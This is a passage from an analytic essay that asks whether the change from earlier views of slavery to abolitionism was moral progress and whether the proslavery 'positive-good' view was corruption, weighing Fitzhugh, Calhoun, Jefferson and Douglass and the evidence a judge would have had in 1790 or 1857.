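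None of this answers Fitzhugh's complaint about free labour. Many abolitionists had little to say about it, and in the first issue of *The Liberator* Garrison criticized people who stirred up workers against the rich. Davis's explanation of what such reformers overlooked fits these abolitionists well. Fitzhugh had found a real anomaly in their view, which people later began to address through unions, factory laws and pensions. None of these required owning workers, so the anomaly is no argument for slavery.

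### A verdict on each change

The move from the earlier view to abolitionism counts as progress. Abolitionists could explain what had kept decent people from seeing the wrong, and slaveholders such as Brisbane had found the problem by their own standards. Holders of the earlier view could explain abolitionists only as ignorant outsiders, which many weren't, or as reckless, a charge that the West Indian peace had weakened. The causes of the change remain uncertain, since historians still argue over Williams and some supporters surely followed their neighbours. A fair judge would also count the abolitionists' reading of the Bible and their complacency about wages against them.

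The move to the positive-good view counts as corruption because Jefferson's account of how mastery spoils judgement explains it well, while Calhoun's account of Jefferson misreports him. It is less certain how many people changed their view. Larry Tise, in *Proslavery* (1987), found defences of slavery as a good long before the 1830s, including some by northerners, so some of Calhoun's allies may never have held the earlier view. Calhoun also correctly predicted that the agitation over slavery would bring North and South into deadly conflict. But he had promised that the South would never surrender slavery, so he was partly predicting what his own side would do.

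These verdicts depend to some extent on our already knowing that slavery is wrong. Smyth thinks it "strains credulity" that any of us believes this mainly because we reflected on it and found it reasonable. We inherited the belief, and it makes Douglass's argument easier for us to accept than it was for his contemporaries. It also affects what we count as evidence; a planter, for example, would have given the sugar exports the most weight and the escapes the least.

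The judge can try disguising the case. She could tell readers who don't know the subject about an institution that nobody asks to join and whose members keep trying to leave. Its defenders make it a crime to teach members to read, refuse to hear petitions against it, and call those who run away ill. Most readers would suspect something like a sect. But she could also describe an arrangement that guarantees care in old age, whose critics mostly live elsewhere, and whose abolition in a nearby country damaged the economy. Both descriptions are true as far as they go, so she has to give readers both, and they would probably be less unanimous than we are.

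Part of the case against the positive-good view doesn't depend on modern values. Someone who thought slaves' lives didn't matter could ignore the escapes and the laws against teaching slaves to read, but Calhoun and Fitzhugh couldn't, because they claimed that slavery was good for the slaves. The verdict in favour of abolitionism depends more on a shared premise. Jefferson granted it when he called slavery unjust, but Aristotle, who thought some people were slaves by nature, would not have.

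The evidence available to a judge also depends on when she lives. In 1790 she would have had Jefferson's admissions but no West Indian emancipation to study and few published accounts by people who had been slaves, so she might reasonably have withheld a verdict. By 1857 she could have read Douglass and Northup, studied twenty years of freedom in the islands, and looked up the southern statutes, without knowing how the argument over slavery would end.
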